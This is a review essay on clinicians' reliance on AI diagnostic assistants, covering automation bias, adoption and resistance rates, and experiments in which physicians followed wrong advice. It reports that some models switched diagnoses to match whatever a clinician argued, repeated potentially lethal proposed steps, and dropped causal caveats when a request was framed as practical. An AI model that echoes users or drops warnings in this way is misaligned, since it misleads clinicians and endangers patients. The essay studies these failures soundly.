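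An assistant works only from what someone has typed, dictated or measured. It can find an old scan in a long record faster than a physician. But if nobody wrote down that a patient's pain moved to the back, even an accurate summary of the notes will leave that out.

Framing matters most because the later stages depend on it. If the assistant has labelled the case a heart attack, the test results it predicts, the drug it proposes and the complications it lists will probably all fit that diagnosis. The physician then reads several consistent paragraphs that look like separate pieces of evidence but all rest on one guess.

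An assistant might help most by writing down expectations. Experts often form them without stating them, so nobody else can see when one fails. Before the next blood test, an assistant could record which result would count against the diagnosis, and a nurse who came on shift later could notice if that result came back. However, a failed prediction might surprise the physician less if she had only read it than if she had made it herself.

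When a physician simulates an action with the assistant, the wording of the question determines what the physician tests. Asking "What could go wrong with this drug?" will bring up bleeding and allergies, while asking "What would this drug do if he isn't having a heart attack?" also tests the assumption that he is having one.

### Four ways in which checks could weaken

The simplest explanation is that physicians anchor on the assistant's diagnosis. The best evidence comes from trials in which physicians receive wrong advice. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports that in a trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of AI training. This drop shows that the advice influenced them, but not whether they anchored on it or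 abandoned a correct diagnosis of their own.

Physicians can also anchor on their own ideas. Goh's team proposed that some physicians in the diagnosis trial dismissed correct suggestions from GPT-4 because these contradicted their first impressions. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test this.

An assistant could also draw attention away from the raw data. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed this in a 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, summarises their conclusion that complacency and automation bias both come from how people allocate limited attention, and that people skip independent verification most when their mental load is high. On this account, the busy physician turns to the patient in the next bay and does not get round to checking the original heart tracing, without ever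 having decided to trust the summary.

The account is based on older kinds of automation, but some newer results fit it. The pharmacists saved time partly because the system had picked out the suspicious prescriptions for them, which helps only if the prescriptions it didn't flag are safe. *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making*, a 2024 study of wrist injuries, found that physicians ordered an extra CT scan in 14% of cases with an image-reading AI and 28% without it. The AI had replaced a check, but the physicians' diagnoses were no less accurate (95% correct with the AI and 89% without it, a difference that could be due to chance). When an AI works well, dropping a check can spare patients a scan without making diagnoses worse.

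Experts may also take fluent prose as a sign that nothing is missing, though the evidence for this is the thinnest. *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a review, reports a warning from viewpoint and survey papers that fluent output encourages premature acceptance. Okumura's experiments do show that caveats can disappear from an answer when someone wants to act on it. Okumura gave four current models statistical findings too weak to show cause and effect. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, 92–100% of the answers included a warning about this, but when it asked for practical advice, only 7–18% did. A one-line request to reconsider the causal relationships brought the warning back in 71–100% of cases.

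Those scenarios concerned business decisions, and the experiment had no human readers, so it could not measure how people check what they read. A direct test would give experts the same content as flowing prose and as a bare list, and compare what they verify.

Finally, people may commit to an answer more readily when an assistant has already given them one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a preprint, reports five online experiments that tested this with 3,132 people. Earlier "cognitive surrender" experiments had counted right and wrong answers but not measured whether people declined to answer. In the new experiments, each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language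 model nearly always got wrong.

People working alone withheld an answer on 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI did so on 6%. In a replication with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people working alone answered 28% of questions correctly, compared with 9% for people who could consult the AI. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, people working alone rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, and those with the AI rated it at 76.

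Financial incentives helped only a little. The researchers paid people 10 cents for each right answer, charged them 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this at every question. Those with the AI then withheld 8% of answers, still far below the 41% among those without it. The AI's answer had much the same effect when it appeared without a request, as an automatic summary would in an emergency department.

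People with the AI gave fewer right answers, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some participants gave up answers they knew or could have reached. Some may have recalled the right answer and dropped it, while others may never have tried to recall one. Only the first group would have made a harmful reversal, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two groups.

These results do not transfer easily to experts. The participants were members of the public answering trivia without a deadline. Answering more often would also be sensible with an AI that is usually right, a case Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested. Nor can a physician stop at "I don't know". For her, withholding judgement means keeping two diagnoses open while she orders a scan, an option the film questions did not offer.

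### How the expert's first guess returns as agreement

An error can also start with the expert. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, argues that people often bring a belief to a language model and ask it leading questions. Suppose the physician types, "Man, 54, chest pain, probably a heart attack, what next?" The assistant's answer will depend partly on her guess. If it lists a heart attack first, she may count this as a second opinion, even though it partly reflects her own.

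Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how strongly a clinician's view shapes the answer. They took 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, removed the doctors' reasoning and gave the cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

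- The model received only the case.
- The model also received an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and appropriate next steps.
- The model received a list from which the researchers had removed the right diagnosis, with next steps that an inexperienced doctor might propose. Clinicians rated nearly all of these steps as potentially harmful.

The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but the clinician's content still appeared in their answers. When the models were given the expert's list, the share of answers sharing at least three diagnoses with it rose from 66% to 94%. The right diagnosis appeared 20.4 percentage points more often with the expert's list, partly because the models could copy it, and 5.4 points less often with the misleading list.

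The misleading list affected some models much more than others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the proposed steps that clinicians had judged capable of causing death. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its high reasoning setting.

Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a clinician argues with the model. GPT-4o switched every time when its diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, and 97% of the time when its diagnosis was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. A switch by GPT-4o therefore multiplies the odds that the clinician is right by only about 1.03 (1.00/0.97), which makes it almost worthless as evidence. GPT-5 with reasoning switched in about 27% of cases when the clinician was right and 6–7% when the clinician was wrong, so its agreement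 would multiply the odds by about four. But it also kept its wrong diagnosis nearly three times out of four. The clinician cannot tell from the wording of an answer which kind of model she is using.

It also matters whether the clinician or the AI answers first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians worked with an AI. The AI repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A physician who wants an independent opinion should therefore describe the findings and leave out her diagnosis, but she then risks anchoring on the AI's reply.

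Lopez and colleagues found that adding a statement of uncertainty to the clinician's input, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", also helped. It recovered the lost diagnoses in all three models they tried it on and preserved the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

The study shows that the guess shapes the answer, but no clinician read these answers, so it does not show that they make a physician more confident or less likely to measure the second arm. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and a hospital would have to repeat the test on whichever model it plans to use.

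### When the assistant acts as the check

An assistant can also bring up a diagnosis that the expert has forgotten. People under pressure tend to think of what is common or recent. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence that physicians overweight diagnoses they have seen recently, and that tired and burnt-out physicians report more major errors. A language model does not get tired, and it can list a rare disease as quickly as a common one.

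In the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had carefully prepared, achieved a median score of 92%. This was well above the scores of physicians with or without access to the model, which suggests how much it could help. But physicians with access scored hardly better than those without, so most of the model's advantage did not carry over to their answers. More of it did in the management trial, where physicians with GPT-4 scored about 12 points higher on the questions that tested diagnostic decisions.

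In a more recent study, physicians used the AI during the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations with the AI (75%) and 78 of 120 without it (65%). After adjustment, the difference is about one more correct list for every eight consultations (confidence interval about four to 37). The consultations were simulated, and primary care usually allows more time than an emergency, but the result is direct evidence that an AI can improve a physician's list of possible diagnoses during a live conversation.

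Giving physicians a list of possible diagnoses does not guarantee that they will use it. In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a 2021 trial with an older kind of AI, 11 physicians received an automatically generated list and 11 did not. Both groups took a similar time per case and wrote down about the same number of diagnoses (medians of 2.9 and 2.8).

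An assistant can catch an expert's error only if it is right when the expert is wrong. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented hospital that reviews 1,000 cases. Only the clinicians are wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. Both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases if their errors were independent, and the higher actual rate means they tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Still, the model is right in 8 of every 9.5 cases that the clinicians get wrong. The hospital gains if its doctors accept those corrections and reject the model's own errors, but it could lose nearly as much if they did the reverse.

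In practice, the overlap between physicians' errors and the assistant's will vary with the disease and the information available. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other. But they also cite evidence from breast screening that cancers radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. A torn aorta that looks like a heart attack in the notes may mislead both the physician and the assistant. The assistant may still help if it suggests a question that the notes don't answer.

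The physician must also be able to act on the alternative before she gives the drug. A list of ten causes of chest pain adds little, since she learned them at medical school and cannot test for all of them in two minutes. If the assistant instead suggests asking the patient whether the pain was worst in the first second, she can do that while a nurse prepares the drug.

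## Measuring whether people accept good advice and resist bad advice

Amoei and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that benefits from its AI assistant only if its doctors accept the assistant's corrections and reject its errors. The share of correct final answers cannot show how well doctors do either. It can even rise while doctors check less, because doctors who copy an assistant more accurate than they are will score higher than they did alone.

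### Sorting cases by who was right

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to measure the two behaviours separately. The expert answers a case alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. If she and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. The informative cases are those in which only one of them was right:

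- The adoption rate applies where the expert was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share of these cases in which she changes to the AI's answer. Researchers call it relative AI reliance (RAIR).
- The resistance rate applies where the expert was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share of these cases in which she keeps her answer. Researchers call it relative self-reliance (RSR).

A harmful reversal is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's advice. An expert who always copies the AI has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, while one who always ignores it has the reverse. An expert who could always tell whether the AI's advice was right would score 100% on both.

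*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports how often 46 physicians working in dermatology accepted good advice and how often they resisted bad advice. Each physician answered 16 written multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The AI assistant, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook, answers from the passages it finds and cites the ones it used. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

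Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 87 right answers. The table sorts the decisions by who was right at first. Some of its counts were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician first right | 473 (467 kept, 6 lost) | 48 (31 kept, 17 lost) | 521 |
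| Physician first wrong | 171 (110 corrected, 61 still wrong) | 44 (none corrected) | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

The adoption rate was therefore 110 of 171 (64%) and the resistance rate 31 of 48 (65%). Of the 23 harmful reversals, 17 happened when CORA was wrong. The other six happened when the physician and CORA had both been right, so wrong advice cannot explain them. A physician may have had second thoughts, and the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA.

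Many studies use a simpler measure called over-reliance, which counts how often people end up wrong when the AI is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out how the two approaches classify the same cases. Measured as over-reliance, the physicians relied too much on CORA in 61 of 92 cases (66%), but they had already been wrong in 44 of those 61 before seeing its answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, found 13 studies that used over-reliance and 9 that used the resistance rate. A purchaser comparing two suppliers' figures needs to know which cases each one counts.

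### Why accuracy alone favours copying

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and the physicians were right in 82.6%, so they would have been more accurate if they had copied all of its answers. But their resistance rate would have fallen from 65% to zero, and their harmful reversals would have risen from 23 to 48. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would still have preferred physicians who copied every answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a change in an assistant can raise accuracy just by getting people to follow more of its advice.

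Explanations can improve how people respond to AI advice on average without making them measurably better at catching its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance, meaning following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

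Copying an AI's advice can be reasonable. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. A low resistance rate may then reflect errors that nobody could have caught. In the dermatology study, however, physicians would have scored 94% if they had always picked the right answer when either they or CORA had it, so they could have scored higher by telling good advice from bad.

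Copying is also safe only if the assistant stays as accurate in use as it was in the test. Chanda and colleagues drew their questions from those for which CORA classified the evidence it had found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. Emergency departments see patients without this filtering, so an assistant may be less accurate there.

### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

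The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought the cited passages supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

They had good reason to pay attention to the passages. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians saw support for its answer in the passages, and 66% of the time otherwise. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues suspect that such passages do more harm than no citation, because they make a wrong answer look verified.

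The study cannot prove this, because the physicians judged the support themselves and the researchers did not assign it at random. The physicians also judged it after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician may have been readier to see support for that answer if it had already persuaded her or if she was unsure of her own. The bottom row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

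*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways people use AI advice badly. They can follow it too often or too rarely overall, or they can follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. When a passage seemed to support CORA, physicians barely told good advice from bad, since those who had been wrong switched to its right answer 77% of the time and those who had been right gave up their answer 65% of the time. Telling them to trust CORA less would probably have saved some right answers, but it would also have prevented some corrections.

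### When advice does more good than harm

The two rates show how people respond to advice, but its overall effect also depends on how often each kind of case comes up. Let *a* be the number of cases in which the expert is first wrong and the AI right, and *b* the number in which the expert is first right and the AI wrong. With adoption rate *A* and resistance rate *R*, the expert gains *a* × *A* right answers and loses *b* × (1 − *R*). Advice therefore helps on average as long as

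*a* × *A* > *b* × (1 − *R*), or equivalently *b*/*a* < *A*/(1 − *R*).

In the dermatology study, the gain was 171 × 0.643, or 110, and the loss was 48 × 0.354, or 17. Subtracting the loss and the six reversals in which CORA had been right leaves a net gain of 87. The break-even ratio is 0.643/0.354, or about 1.8. At these rates, the advice would do more harm than good if cases in which only CORA was wrong were more than about 1.8 times as common as cases in which only the physician was wrong. The actual ratio was 48 to 171, or 0.28, well below break-even.

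The figure of 1.8 is uncertain. It would be about 1.2 if both rates were at the lower ends of their confidence intervals, and about 3.3 if both were at the upper ends.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) calls this ratio the appropriate reliance ratio. At a ratio of 1, people accept wrong advice as readily as right advice, and the rule reduces to *a* > *b*, so the AI helps only if it is more accurate than the expert. The further the ratio rises above 1, the less accurate the AI can be and still help, so an expert who judges advice well can benefit from an AI less accurate than she is.

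The same assistant can therefore help one group and harm another. Suppose a department's specialists are wrong in 5% of cases and CORA in 12.5%, with their errors independent. In 1,000 cases, only the specialists would be wrong in about 44, and only CORA would be wrong in about 119, or 2.7 times as many. If the specialists adopted good advice and resisted bad advice at the rates found in the study, they would correct 28 errors and lose 42 right answers. Specialists might resist wrong advice better than the physicians in the study did, so the hospital would have to measure its own specialists' rates.

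### Counting harm instead of answers

The rule so far treats every answer as equally important. Multiplying each side by the average effect on the patient accounts for severity, so that the advice helps if *a* × *A* × (benefit per correction) exceeds *b* × (1 − *R*) × (harm per reversal). In the dermatology study, physicians made 110 corrections and 23 harmful reversals, including the six in which CORA was right. If an average reversal does five times as much harm as an average correction does good, the 23 reversals count as 115, and the clear benefit becomes a slight loss. Harm and benefit are equal when the ratio is 110/23, or about 4.8.

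In chest pain, the weights could differ far more than this. Suppose a hospital gives a weight of 1 to a correction that spares a patient an unnecessary night under observation, and a weight of 50 to a reversal that leads a physician to give anti-clotting drugs to a patient with a torn aorta. Three such reversals would outweigh 110 such corrections. The weights can also favour the assistant. One correction that leads a physician to recognise a torn aorta she had mistaken for a heart attack could outweigh dozens of minor reversals.

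Chanda and colleagues call giving up a right answer the more dangerous kind of error. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between an expert who gives up the right answer because of an AI's advice and one who would have been wrong anyway. But the wrong drug harms a patient with a torn aorta equally in both cases. A hospital may have legal or ethical reasons to give extra weight to errors its own software introduced, but it should state that weight separately from the medical harm. It should also set all its weights before it sees the results, because weights chosen afterwards can produce almost any verdict.

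Guo and colleagues raise a related objection to counting answers. If the expert and the AI were about equally likely to be right, following the wrong one is a small mistake even when the result is bad. Following an AI that was clearly less likely to be right is a much larger mistake. They therefore compare people with an ideal decision maker who has the same information, and measure how much worse people's decisions are expected to turn out. This is fairer than judging by hindsight, but a hospital would need a reliable estimate of how likely each answer was to be right in each kind of case.

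### What pooled studies show

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The meta-analysis found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

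*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion column in the Hindustan Times, reports figures from an analysis of 52 studies, probably the same analysis. Clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, and fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Both accounts are second-hand, so the figures are only a rough guide.

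Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern across 420 papers on people working with generative AI, in medicine and other fields. People with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only small samples of that work. The results also varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular assistant.

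People gained more from AI assistance in experiments where the AI alone outperformed people alone. The break-even rule predicts this, since a more accurate AI offers more corrections and fewer errors.

These analyses compare clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, which shows whether the assistant is worth having. They also compare clinicians using AI with the AI alone to see whether the clinicians improve on its answers, and the dermatologists did not. The first comparison matters more to an emergency department deciding whether to buy an assistant, because somebody has to examine the patient and the AI alone is rarely an option. The second is a warning that the department's physicians may be rejecting good advice, accepting bad advice or both.

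Studies limited to language models in medicine have found similar results. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a model did not always outperform the model alone. They called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Measuring the checks themselves

Adoption and resistance rates measure outcomes, which don't show whether anyone checked the advice. A physician who accepts "probable heart attack" without checking will usually be right, because most patients with that label are having a heart attack. Another physician may ask how the pain began and measure blood pressure in both arms, but still miss a torn aorta because the results are reassuring.

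In the dermatology study, physicians had to judge every cited passage before they could change their answers, so all 23 harmful reversals followed a completed check. The check tested whether the passage supported CORA's answer, but physicians were not required to look for evidence that supported their original answers.

Outcome rates also depend on a first answer that the expert gives before seeing the AI's output. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no such independent judgement, and that people asked for a first answer may stick to it. A physician who has just committed to a diagnosis may resist bad advice better than one who reads the assistant's summary on her way to the patient. A resistance rate measured in the usual way could therefore overstate how well physicians resist bad advice in practice.

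Reliance on a conversational assistant is harder to measure because its reply may not contain a single answer to accept or reject. An omission error involves no wrong advice, so neither the rate of accepting good advice nor the rate of resisting bad advice would count it unless the researchers had decided beforehand how to classify a fact missing from the reply.

Process measures record what the expert does before making a decision. The four in the table cover most of what an observer would need, but each can mislead.

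| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information sought | Which notes, tests and sources she consulted, and in what order | She may open a note without reading it |
| Disconfirming questions | Questions to the patient, a colleague or the assistant whose answer could count against her current frame | She may ask out of routine and ignore the answer |
| Time before commitment | The time from the first cue to the first act that depends on the frame | She may spend the extra time reading the assistant's text |
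| Frame changes | Her working diagnosis at set moments, and what led her to change it | She may move from a right frame to a wrong one |

Counts of activity are a poor measure of whether people accept good advice and resist bad advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of physicians using AI for clinical consultations, those who used the assistant averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it, and the number of messages did not predict how well they did. They also left many of its good suggestions out of their answers. An observer has to look at what physicians asked and what they did with the replies.

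Which material people consult also matters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recorded whether participants based their decisions on the AI's explanation or on the underlying evidence. Those who used the explanation more tended to report relying on the AI more, and those who used the evidence more tended to report relying on it less, though the links were weak. A log that recorded both as "looked further" would not show this difference. In the emergency department, opening the original heart tracing is a stronger check than asking the assistant to explain its summary of the tracing.

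Studies in medicine seldom go this far. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually judged success by short-term results on a task. Process measures can reveal a change much sooner than outcomes can. Suppose the assistant's frame is right for 98 patients in 100, and physicians who used to ask 80 of them how the pain began now ask only 20. The log would show the drop within those 100 patients, but the missing question could have affected the outcome for only two of them, and even then the physician might have found the right diagnosis some other way.

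The wrist-injury study showed that losing a check doesn't necessarily make diagnoses worse, so a drop in checking is still only a reason to investigate further.

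## Judging how well expertise protects against wrong advice

In the dermatology study, physicians kept about two-thirds of their right answers when CORA's advice contradicted them. Experiments in which professionals received wrong advice only partly support the idea that the most experienced staff would keep more because they know more and have more reason to trust their own judgement. Experienced people tend to have more right answers to begin with, but they still give up many of them when a machine gives a different one.

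### From cockpits to mammograms

The cockpit studies by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues were the first clear warning that professionals can also follow wrong advice. In one, airline pilots received a message that an engine was on fire while the engine's other instruments showed nothing wrong. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. An investigator who relies on interviews could therefore hear a sincere but false account of what a pilot checked.

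Telling some pilots in the study that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

The main weakness of the study of pilots was that nobody flew the same scenarios without the aid. The team made that comparison in an experiment with students. Students who monitored a simulated flight with a computer's help missed more events than students who used only the gauges, even though the gauges were always right and the computer was sometimes wrong. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are prone to automation bias.

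Later studies shifted from tasks that rely on instruments to tasks that rely on judgement. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can check the engine temperature, but a radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can only look at the same scan again. Researchers also began to ask whether experience makes a difference, though they often recruited too few senior people to tell. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how advice sways physicians, used only eight cases and a sample skewed towards less experienced physicians.

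In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists with different levels of experience to assign mammograms (X-rays of the breast) to standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The study did not measure how accurately the radiologists would have read the same mammograms without suggestions.

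### How much years of practice help

A Swedish study of ear infections did make that comparison. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care physicians. Participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it, then saw the same photographs in a new order with probability scores that one of the researchers had made up. The scores pointed to the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and to a wrong one for three. Each photograph stayed on screen for 30 seconds both times.

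Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. The researchers also calculated a measure of automation bias, and they treat values above 1 as a sign that the AI is misleading people. The measure fell steadily with experience, from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of practice. The researchers conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

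That conclusion goes too far. The published counts show that the measure is the number of right answers people gave up after a wrong suggestion, divided by the number they kept. Across all participants, that is 174 divided by 148, or about 1.2. A value of 1 means that people gave up half of their right answers, which is little protection. If *B* is the bias measure, the resistance rate (the share of right answers kept) is 1/(1 + *B*), which gives the figures in the last column below.

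| Experience | Accuracy on the three photographs, alone | Accuracy with the wrong suggestion | Bias measure | Resistance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 1.4 | 42% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 1.2 | 45% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 1.1 | 48% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 0.9 | 53% |

After wrong advice, the most experienced physicians kept slightly more than half of their right answers, and students kept slightly less than half. The experienced group's accuracy fell by more percentage points than any other group's because a larger share of its initial answers were right. The difference in the share kept could be due to chance, since it is based on only about 57 initially right answers from the most experienced physicians and 77 from the students.

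Some of these reversals would probably have happened without a wrong suggestion, because people who classify a difficult photograph twice do not always give the same answer. Participants gave up 9% of their right answers (284) even when the AI agreed with them. They gave up 54% when it disagreed, which is far more than inconsistency is likely to explain.

The three photographs were also unusually hard to classify, as Hedman and colleagues acknowledge. One showed a badly deformed eardrum, and participants working alone classified the three correctly only 41% of the time. Years of practice are a rough measure of skill here, since a physician can work for a decade without examining many ears.

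### Physicians trained to use AI

Experienced physicians may have no experience with AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had at least taken a course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

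Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points for reasoning and 18 for the most likely diagnosis. These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the most likely diagnosis.

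The physicians did not have to use ChatGPT's advice, but about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. This suggests that the errors did not put many of them off.

The trial had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice and cannot show how physicians would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so training may have prevented some errors, but trained physicians were clearly still vulnerable to bad advice. The same research team has since tested behavioural nudges as a remedy (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

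A larger study tested advice that researchers had manipulated to encourage harmful choices. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by the physician Brian Hudes, describes the study, a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. Physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the decisions that the manipulated advice targeted, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

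The 2.0% baseline is low partly because those physicians had good advice. Without any advice, they might have made more harmful choices. Someone who steers advice towards harm can also choose decisions where a bad option looks reasonable, whereas a model's ordinary errors are not selected this way. The result is therefore a better guide to sabotage than to everyday use, but it does show that physicians can follow harmful advice without suspecting that it is wrong.

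### When outcomes contradict the machine

A professional who misses an error at first might notice later that the AI's advice doesn't work. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician decided whether to treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

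In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the labels were worthless because 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Yet physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. If they had treated both groups at the higher rate, about five more of the 30 patients in the second group would have recovered. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference in percentage points between the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients.

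The drug did nothing in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, although the correct rating was zero.

The physicians' choices made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. Their ratings for that group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. They may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and ignored how often untreated patients did.

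The first experiment was a hard test because a typical physician treated only about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers that small, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 10 percentage points or more about half the time. A physician who partly believed the labels at first could reasonably have kept some of that belief. This explanation fits the second experiment less well, because each physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, enough to cast serious doubt on a drug rated at 47 or 68.

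Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025 among members of the public, so medical training did not seem to help. But the disease was invented, so physicians had only the labels and the recoveries to go on. The instructions also didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI, and physicians usually have good reason to follow an established classification. The researchers accept that some participants may have been deferring sensibly rather than failing to learn. In the first experiment, they found no sign that physicians with a better opinion of AI treated the two groups more differently.

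These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well an emergency physician would resist bad advice on chest pain, which she can compare with what she knows. But they are relevant to whether she will discover over time that an assistant is unreliable. She would have few outcomes to learn from, would never hear about many of them, and would have influenced them through her own decisions.

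### Where experts resisted or came to little harm

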